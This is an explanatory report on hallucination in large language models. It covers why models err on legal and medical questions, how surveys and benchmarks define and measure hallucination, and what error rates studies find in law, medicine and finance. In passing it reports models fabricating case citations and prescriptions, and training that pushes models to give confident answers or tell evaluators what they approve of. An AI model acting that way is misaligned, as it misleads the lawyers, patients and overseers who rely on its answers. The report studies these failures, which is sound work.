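New wording alone seems to do little harm. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no difference in accuracy between published questions and new questions written by experts. The risk is greater when a case resembles a familiar one but differs in the detail that decides it. The homeowner's file resembles thousands of older files in which the owner had three years, and differs only in the date she found the crack.

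### Missing case facts and false premises

If the lawyers leave the discovery date out of the prompt, the assistant should ask for it. An assistant that answers anyway has to assume a date. Suppose 60% of the owners who contact the office filed in time, and nothing else in the prompt bears on the date. Always answering "in time" would then be right in 60% of cases, and more legal knowledge could not raise that figure. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), cites a medical example in which GPT-3, a much older model, responded to incomplete clinical prompts with fluent but invented prescriptions.

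A question can also contain a false premise, as when a lawyer asks how the "foundation extension" affects the homeowner's deadline but no such extension exists. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names, such as the legal term "reversion nullius", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

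The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, and 42% of the time when asked what the term meant. The model could often identify a term as invented, but it often explained the term anyway when the question assumed it was real. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps commercial assistants abstain, because a search for an invented term finds nothing.

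### When retrieval goes wrong

Searching for the current law addresses several of these causes, if the search returns the right text. Prior and colleagues built a system that takes the date of the events from the question and searches only the statute as it stood on that date. On questions about recent amendments, the system raised ChatGPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes from 40% to 83%, while ordinary web search raised it only to 47%.

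Web search could even lower accuracy when an older version of the law applied. On 113 such questions, ChatGPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time without search, 47% with web search and 73% with the date filter. Models with web search also scored much higher on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, which suggests that the search tended to return newer versions.

Retrieved text can also contradict something the model has learned correctly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without them. Stating when the old document stopped applying helped the larger models. In the law office, the page from the outdated handbook could also mislead an assistant that had learned about the amendment in training, unless the page carried a date.

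A search may find only part of what a case requires. Prior and colleagues included 84 questions that each needed several provisions, and one version of their system retrieved the six closest passages. ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of these questions because the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all of them and reached the right outcome on 74%, but identified the complete legal basis on only 20%. When it chose sections from the statute's table of contents instead, it identified the complete legal basis on 35%, so gaps in the retrieved text probably explain part of the problem. For the homeowner, a search that returned the two-year period but missed the section on extensions would lead to the omission described earlier.

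Irrelevant text also makes specialised decisions harder. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) placed legal questions among sentences describing scenery, and concluded that such padding, which is known to affect models in other fields, seems to affect them in law too. Retrieved passages are harder to ignore than scenery because they usually concern the same subject as the question.

### Fine-tuning on specialist text

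A developer can also train a model further on medical or legal text, which often helps. *Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical tests, found that medically fine-tuned models almost always did better than the original models. But adding facts in this way can make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts it did not know. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on other, well-known facts was 55.8% after full training, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early, before it had absorbed most of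 the new facts.

Later researchers reproduced the effect and found ways to reduce it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. There was no such decline when the training set contained only known facts. The researchers then used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The drop in accuracy shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

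The main cause appears to be interference between similar facts. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented city-like name, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that if every training example about one type of fact, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy. Limitation periods closely resemble one another, so an office that trained its assistant on amended periods might make it less accurate about the others.

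Fine-tuning does not reliably teach a model to abstain. On invented medical terms, Jung and Gonen measured a hallucination rate of 47% for the medical model MedGemma, compared with 90% for a general model. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM did worse than its general counterpart, with a rate of 90% compared with 64%.

### How errors combine

A decision may depend on many facts. If it depends on ten, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The same figure holds for a chain of ten dependent steps if the model gets each step right 95% of the time when all earlier steps were right.

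If ten facts are each right 95% of the time but their errors are not independent, the chance that all ten are right depends on how often the errors occur together. It is 95% if they always occur together and 50% if no two ever occur in the same case. Errors in specialised work often have a common source, such as an outdated statute. Suppose that in 4% of cases the assistant uses an outdated text that makes all ten facts wrong, and that in the remaining cases each fact has an independent error rate of about 1%. Each fact is still right 95% of the time overall, but all ten are right in about 86% of cases.

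Shared errors therefore leave more decisions fully correct, but they are harder to detect. The wrong period, deadline and conclusion all agree with one another in the 4% of cases with the outdated text. Repeating the question may not reveal the error. In Feng's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same wrong figure twice on 51 of the 153 questions, so abstaining when two answers differ would not have caught any of those 51 errors. A second model may also make the same error. In the medical genetics test, models from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

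### Knowing a rule and applying it

Strong models know a great deal of specialist material, which is evidence against ignorance as the cause of these errors. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination. Experts also make mistakes. When *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested decisions about which US state's law governs a case, human judges made errors in some settings where GPT-4o made none.

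In the study of Chinese judgments, lack of knowledge explains little of the failure. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues showed the nine models a provision and asked whether it came from the new code or an older statute, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. All nine also scored above 80% on abstract questions about when each version applies, yet they chose the wrong version for actual cases. Adding a hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to just over 0.1. Without a hint, more reasoning effort rarely helped, and a lawyer would know to give the hint only after noticing that the date matters.

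Exam scores can hide the same weakness. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined how four open models reasoned about questions from Spain's exam for specialist medical training. In between 13% and 38% of their correct answers, the models rejected one of the other options for a wrong reason. Medical fine-tuning made no detectable difference. These answers still earn full marks, but the same faulty reasoning could lead a model to rule out the right diagnosis for a hospital patient.

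The person who relies on the answer usually can't tell which of these failures has occurred. "The period is three years, so she had until 14 May 2027" could come from an outdated handbook, another state's law or a failure to apply an amendment that the model knows. The arithmetic would look right to the homeowner, and only someone who already knew about the amendment would notice the error. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that people rely on a system that fails 5% of the time in ways they would not rely on one that fails 30% of the time, so a good record makes them less likely to check its answers.

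## What do the surveys of hallucination establish?

The main surveys from 2025 and 2026 agree that hallucinations can originate at every stage of building and using a model, and that no single remedy removes them all. They disagree about which errors to call hallucinations and about whether a model could ever be free of them. The studies they collect differ too much to give a single hallucination rate, so current figures have to come from separate factuality tests.

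### Shared categories, different lists of causes

The usual categories of hallucination come from older work on translation and summarisation. Liu and colleagues trace the term to translation research from 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage the source did not support, even if the passage was true. In 2023, a survey by Ji and colleagues helped standardise the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Another survey that year, by Lei Huang and colleagues, separated factuality from faithfulness.

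Later surveys build on these categories. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes logical inconsistency a third main type and gives more space to mathematical theory. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews only fixes that leave the trained model unchanged. The survey by Lin and colleagues, which supplied the equations for the agent loop, covers only agents.

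| Survey | What it covers | How it sorts hallucinations | Where it places the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman | Causes, detection, reduction, benchmarks | Intrinsic or extrinsic; factuality or faithfulness | Data, architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, generation |
| Lamba and colleagues | Causes, detection, reduction, prevention, benchmarks | By the stage at which they arise | Data, training, generation |
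| Cossio | Types, causes, users' biases, benchmarks, reduction | Both older pairs, plus specific forms such as confusion about dates | Data, model, prompt |
| Li and colleagues | Theory, causes, evaluation, detection, reduction | Factual, faithfulness, logical | Mathematical limits, data, learning and recall |
| Huang | 116 works on fixes at the time of use and their foundations | Factuality or faithfulness | Missing facts, ignored evidence, unchecked claims |

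The surveys' lists of causes overlap heavily. The causes related to data include false, outdated, conflicting and rare information. Alansari and Luqman give the example of Thomas Edison, whom many texts wrongly credit as the sole inventor of the light bulb. Lamba and colleagues also list faulty training examples. In XSum, a collection of news articles paired with summaries, some reference summaries contain details missing from the article, and a model trained on them learns to add details of its own.

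Alansari and Luqman list exposure bias among the causes of hallucination that arise in training. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues from its own output, so one wrong token can lead to several more. They also blame post-training that pushes a model to give definite answers beyond its knowledge, or to say what its evaluators will approve of. The causes they list for the generation stage are vague prompts, random sampling and questions that require combining several facts.

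The surveys contradict each other on sampling. Alansari and Luqman write that always choosing the most probable token minimises the risk of hallucination, while more random sampling raises it. Lamba and colleagues warn that choosing the most probable token and using low temperatures can make hallucination worse by reinforcing a wrong association. Both effects are possible. A low temperature helps if the assistant's most probable answer to the homeowner's question is the correct one, "two years", but if it is "three years", the assistant will repeat that error almost every time.

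Some differences between the surveys are only in how they categorise causes. Cossio puts sampling methods under the model, whereas Alansari and Luqman put them under generation. More importantly, a list of causes doesn't show how much each one contributes. Lamba and colleagues' summary table links each of ten causes to one representative paper but gives no estimate of each cause's share of errors.

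### The dispute over definition

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should first state what counts as true for the task. Their definition has four parts.

- The **reference world model**, W, contains the facts and rules against which the evaluator judges the answer.
- The **view**, V, is the part of that world the model can see.
- The **conflict policy**, P, determines which source prevails when two disagree.
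- The **truth function**, T, labels each claim in the answer true, false or unknown.

An answer to input x is a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in it, under the chosen W and P. In the homeowner's case, W could be her file and the statute in force, V her file and the old handbook page, and P a rule that the statute overrides the handbook. The claim "The period is three years" is then false. If the lawyers had asked only for a summary of the handbook page, W would be that page and the same claim would be true.

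This approach works best where a computer can represent the whole reference world. In chess, a program can generate any number of positions and check a claim such as "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board and the rules, without human graders. Liu and colleagues accept that open questions have no such complete reference, and suggest using a fixed source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. A score then measures agreement with that source, including its errors.

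They present the definition as a unification of earlier ones, but it treats unverifiable claims differently from Ji and colleagues, who count them as extrinsic hallucinations. Under the new definition, such a claim is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination unless the evaluator decides to treat everything outside the source as false. This choice can greatly change a result. At the sixth step of the *LLMpedia* experiment, including unverifiable statements raises GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate from below 2% to 44%.

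Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. If a model internally represents its uncertainty but has learned to sound sure, its false claim would be an incentive error instead. However, their formal test checks only the claims in the output, and both kinds of error can produce the same sentence.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count only confident errors as hallucinations. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had made this distinction in their own work.

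Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by whether the model can answer correctly when they reword the question, vary the instructions or change the sampling settings, without adding any information. If any attempt succeeds, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. If every attempt gives a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

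In a re-evaluation of 14 existing methods on two models, the methods for reducing hallucination worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, so a detector can score well largely by finding answers that already express doubt.

The labels also have weaknesses. Each label covers all the model's attempts at a question, across hundreds of combinations of wording and settings, so one lucky guess can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion. And if the model never answers correctly but says "I don't know" to one rewording, the error falls into the "uncertain" group, even if the model gave a confident wrong answer to the user's original question.

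The choice of definition also explains much of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio says it is, citing a proof from computability theory. The proof lists the possible models, including each stage of their training, and pairs each with a question. It then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the paired model's output, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. Any output other than the single correct one counts as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues do not count abstention as an error, so their claim that a model can avoid hallucination is compatible with the proof. Because the proof defines the correct answers so that each model fails, it does not show how often models err on ordinary questions.

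### Self-correction as a remedy

The surveys treat self-correction as useful but insufficient. Alansari and Luqman describe chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them and revises. In the most accurate version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt and then compares the answers with the draft. But Alansari and Luqman warn that self-correction is not guaranteed to remove errors, and that revision may amplify a mistake if the original reasoning was flawed.

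Huang says this limit arises because a model that checks its own draft "still shares model knowledge" with the draft. Sampling the model repeatedly can reveal disagreement, but agreement between samples does not independently confirm the answer. For example, an assistant that has learned only the three-year rule could write a good test question, "How long is the limitation period?", and answer it with the same wrong figure.

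Lamba and colleagues cite a study of self-reflection in answering medical questions, in which the rate of inconsistency fell from 8.69% to 7.38%, a relative reduction of about 15%. They label the method "not standalone". The net change does not show how many answers the revision corrected and how many it made worse.

Cossio concludes from the inevitability proof that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations, so external safeguards are essential. The proof supports only the claim that self-correction cannot remove every error on every possible set of questions. It is consistent with a method that removes 1% of errors in practice or one that removes 99%.

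A more precise verdict is difficult because the surveys group together methods with different sources of feedback. Under "iterative refinement", Alansari and Luqman discuss both Self-Refine, where one model writes, criticises and revises, and Reflexion, where an evaluator judges each attempt and the agent stores lessons from its failures. If Reflexion does better, the evaluator may be the reason. Huang's review contains little evidence on revision in particular. Of its 116 works, it assigns 48 to methods that alter a model's internal activations and only five to the revision of finished claims.

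### Why a survey yields no single rate

Surveys often collect results measured in incompatible units. In Lamba and colleagues' comparison of remedies, retrieval adds 10 percentage points of exact-match accuracy on one set of questions, training on AI feedback produces a 71% win rate in comparisons of answers, and a calibration method lowers calibration error from 2.54 to 1.14. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, and they don't show which remedy works best.

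How the surveys select papers also affects what they can establish. Lamba and colleagues began with 157 articles published between 2020 and 2025 and kept 30. They excluded 58 because they could not obtain the full text. Several of their examples concern GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are far weaker than current models. The surveys also draw on many of the same papers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

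A survey can establish that a type of failure exists, bring together the proposed explanations and show which assumptions researchers have not tested. For example, 15% of the 91 papers in Kim and colleagues' audit concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of those had never tested whether rewording the question or changing the settings would fix the error. To find out how often a particular model is wrong, researchers have to give every model the same questions and grade the answers by the same rules.

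### How general factuality tests work

One kind of test asks short factual questions and scores an abstention above a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with about 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and business. It uses the scoring rule for a confidence target of 0.5, under which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

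The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which unusually divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 9 wrong, and declines 1. Its hallucination rate is 9/10, or 90%. A second model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong, and declines 81, has a rate of 9/90, or 10%, even though it gave the same number of wrong answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer, so a user who wants to know how often its answers are wrong needs the other figures too.

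Another kind of test checks a model's summary of a document against the document itself. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard of this type, using a specially trained model to do the checking. The task requires little knowledge of the world because the document contains everything the summary needs. A low hallucination rate is therefore evidence that a model summarises faithfully, but a faithful summary can repeat false statements from the document.

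Evaluators split long answers into separate claims and check each one against a database or retrieved documents. HALoGEN, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues discuss, works this way. If 18 of 20 claims have support, the answer scores 90%. An answer with only two claims, both supported, scores 100% even if it leaves out most of what the user needed. The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the text. For example, "She filed late, on 2 June 2026" could count as one claim or two.

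### Scores in 2026

At the launch of AA-Omniscience, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the two net scores suggest. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain it, because scores across 86 models were almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones, with a mean difference of 0.2 points.

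The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, and the remaining responses are partial answers or abstentions. The table shows these shares for four models, based on scores Artificial Analysis published at different times in 2026. The figures in the last three columns are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
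|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy is two points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Gemini gave far fewer wrong answers because it withheld a full answer on nearly a quarter of the questions. Gemini scores higher overall whenever the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.13 points. A law office that can look up a missing answer would prefer Gemini, while someone playing a quiz with no penalties would choose GPT-5.5. The top of the ranking also changed shortly before the October revision. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6 Astra first on net score, with 44 to Fable's 43.

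Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can be at most about 66%, well below Fable 5.2's 79%. However, it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with Fable's 12%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. A small model with limited knowledge can achieve a low rate by often declining to answer.

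Model rankings also change between kinds of test. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a comparison on a software company's blog, lists hallucination rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Vectara's test, which checks summaries for unsupported material. Opus 4.7 did better on AA-Omniscience, which scores models on answering or declining factual questions, with a net score of 26 against 20 for GPT-5.5.

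Even one company's figure for one model can depend heavily on how the test is set up. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. About two hours later the page showed 2%, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users.

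Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions for safety reasons, and an optional "fallback" passes them to another Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When the testers counted its refusals as failures, it scored 56% and ranked 94th. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists Fable 5.2's scores with a fallback, so they may partly reflect a second model's answers.

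## How often do models err in law, medicine and finance?

Published error rates in law, medicine and finance range from about 1.5% to more than 50%, largely because the tests count different things. A test may count wrong sentences or whole documents that contain an error. It may count only invented material, or also include misread sources, omissions or wrong final decisions. Court records of false citations document particular cases, but they can't be used to work out how often models err.

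### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known legal figures come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a legal database before answering. The researchers asked about 200 questions on US law and graded the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. The tests date from 2024, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cited the same range in June 2026 as evidence that such tools hallucinate.

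Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that did not support its claim. In the homeowner's case, "She had three years" would count. So would the correct answer, "She had two years", if the assistant attributed it to a real judgment about unpaid rent. The 17% to 33% therefore includes more than invented cases, and a lawyer who checked only that each cited judgment exists would miss many of the errors.

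The newer German-law test by Prior and colleagues scored the outcome separately from the legal reasons. On questions about recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 with ordinary web search got just over half of the outcomes wrong. On questions that needed several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 erred on 26% when the grader scored only the outcome and 80% when it required the complete legal basis.

These rates are probably higher than a law office would normally see, because the researchers chose provisions that had changed or that depend on one another. An office that mostly asks about settled rules would see fewer such errors, but it would also have less reason to consult an assistant.

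### False citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. By late December 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 the total had passed 2,000, Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

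Counting the court decisions that mention invented cases doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. Suppose one AI-assisted filing in 1,000 contains an invented case, and judges mention one in ten of those in a decision. A million AI-assisted filings would lead to 100 decisions, and three million would lead to 300, even though the models were equally accurate. The number of decisions would also rise if opposing lawyers checked citations more often.

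The numerator is also incomplete. When the database held 121 cases, Charlotin noted that it covered only cases that led to a decision, not every fake citation or every use of AI in filings. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. By a provisional count in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these shares do not establish which group errs more often.

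In the next entry, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian (November 2026) understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Lee told the newspaper that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower-court decisions are never published.

Court records are more useful for showing what kinds of error reach a judge. In a 2026 patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas distinguished invented quotations, citations of non-existent cases, and false accounts of real cases. Searching for the case name is enough to find a citation of a non-existent case, but somebody has to read the judgment to find a false account of a real one.

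The 2026 case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, shows how such errors can survive a correction. The plaintiffs' lawyer used a generative AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. The other side pointed out fictitious citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law, and a day later the lawyer filed a corrected brief. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) wrote in an order that this version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. The court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

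The other case arose from a lawsuit against Nevada brothels, brought with the help of lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. A local lawyer had used AI, and the plaintiff's motion and reply contained false citations and misquotes. About a month after the defendant listed the errors in the reply, the plaintiff's lawyers filed amended versions. Judge Andrew Gordon found two critical citation errors in the amended motion. One cited case does not exist, and the other does not address the point. The motion cited both to argue that a contract made under threat is void from the start. The plaintiff's new lawyer later conceded that he could find no Nevada law to support this argument.

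The full headline of Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) overstates what the order found by saying that the corrected version contained additional invented cases. The judge identified one non-existent case in the amended motion and wrote that the errors "remain uncorrected", which suggests that they were left over from the earlier version. In both lawsuits, the lawyers failed to fix the brief despite detailed outside feedback. But neither order establishes that a model wrote the correction, so the lawsuits are not evidence of how well models revise.

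### Generated medical notes and summaries

Hospitals use language models to summarise patient records, which can run to hundreds of notes. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool in Epic's electronic health record software. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers built an automated detector that splits a summary into single facts and checks them for hallucinations. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

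That rate depends on the detector. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and then compared it with physicians' judgements on five others. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine of the 295 facts in those five summaries, or 3%. If they disagreed equally often on the remaining summaries, physicians would have found a rate between 9% and 15%. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger difference. The rate also doesn't measure how many flagged facts could have harmed a patient.

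The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. A good summary can ignore repetitive or irrelevant notes, so this is not an error rate, but it does make omissions more likely, and a detector that checks only the facts in a summary can't find what is missing. The tool was also inconsistent when it repeated the same task. Of 385 pairs of repeated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. Almost all the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but fewer than half were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

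Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions of relevant information in 47% and inaccurate versions of recorded facts in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors. The errors' potential harm, rated from 0 to 7, averaged 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

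A later trial of a stronger model found a very different pattern of errors. Stanford University (2026) gave its hospital doctors a tool that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of patients' stays. The doctors used some of its text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget.

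The model alone can't explain the fall from 42% to 2%. The Stanford doctors judged the drafts during their normal work, whereas reviewers in the emergency study were looking for errors. A busy doctor may overlook an invented detail that a reviewer would catch. But the Stanford doctors knew their patients and could notice an omission that the record would not reveal. One said a draft had highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the hospital stay but was important for the patient's regular doctor to know about.

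Doctors' ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians rated 494 notes that an AI tool had written from recordings of their appointments. They gave one of the top two marks to 86.6% of the notes for accuracy and 82.5% for thoroughness. The remaining 13.4% is not the share of notes with an error, because clinicians might give a high mark to a note with a small mistake or one they didn't notice.

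Rates per sentence are much lower than rates per document. In an audit described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences in generated notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management, or about one sentence in 150 overall.

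*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* tested a model that rewrites heart ultrasound reports for patients, and found one hallucination in 60 reports. The model had wrongly inferred from a minor finding that the patient needed a pacemaker. The observed rate was 1.7%, but with only 60 reports, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%.

### Advice to patients and planted errors

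Patients also ask chatbots medical questions. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (2026), two reviewers checked 432 answers about heart failure against an American clinical guideline and other evidence. They found hallucinations in 40 answers, or 9.3%. The rates were 5.6% for DeepSeek, 7.4% for ChatGPT, 9.3% for Copilot and 14.8% for Perplexity. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 108 answers from each system. DeepSeek's true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.6% and Perplexity's as low as 9.3%.

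Some researchers plant a false detail in the prompt to test whether the model accepts it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine in which chatbots often elaborated on invented medical information. GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate, at 53% of cases, and the worst model's rate was more than 80%, according to Medical Economics (2025). A one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies lowered GPT-4o's rate to 23%.

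A 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* also found that models were more easily misled by false details in hospital discharge notes than by errors in social media conversations. The researchers inserted one false recommendation into real discharge notes. According to HIT Consultant, one note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, which is unsafe, and several models repeated the advice as ordinary guidance. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) gives an error rate of 47% for the notes.

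The 53% and 47% rates apply only to prompts that already contain an error. If 1% of a hospital's records had such an error, and a model accepted it 47% of the time, this kind of failure would affect about one record in 200. These experiments are better evidence of how a model handles bad input than of how often it errs in ordinary use. They are also relevant to agent loops, where a model often receives its own earlier mistakes as input.

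### Models compared with physicians

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. They rated the two kinds about equally good overall, but the model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 for the physicians'.

A test at another hospital group, NYU Langone, had a similar result. In 100 admissions, the AI drafts needed less editing than doctors' own but contained more errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in a generated summary to the note it came from. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, by contrast, reviewers who did not know who wrote each one-line summary rated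 the model's higher for accuracy and completeness than the physicians'. Length may explain part of the disagreement, because a single line leaves less room for mistakes than an account of several days in hospital.

Diagnosing is closer to making a decision than summarising is. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compares its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

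| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the very hard cases but were wrong on 64% of them, compared with 17% for MAI-DxO. The physicians did better on the typical cases, whereas the system's score barely changed, so cases that are hard for a generalist are not necessarily hard for the system. The result is strong evidence that an AI system can diagnose more accurately than generalists when both receive the same information in the same form.

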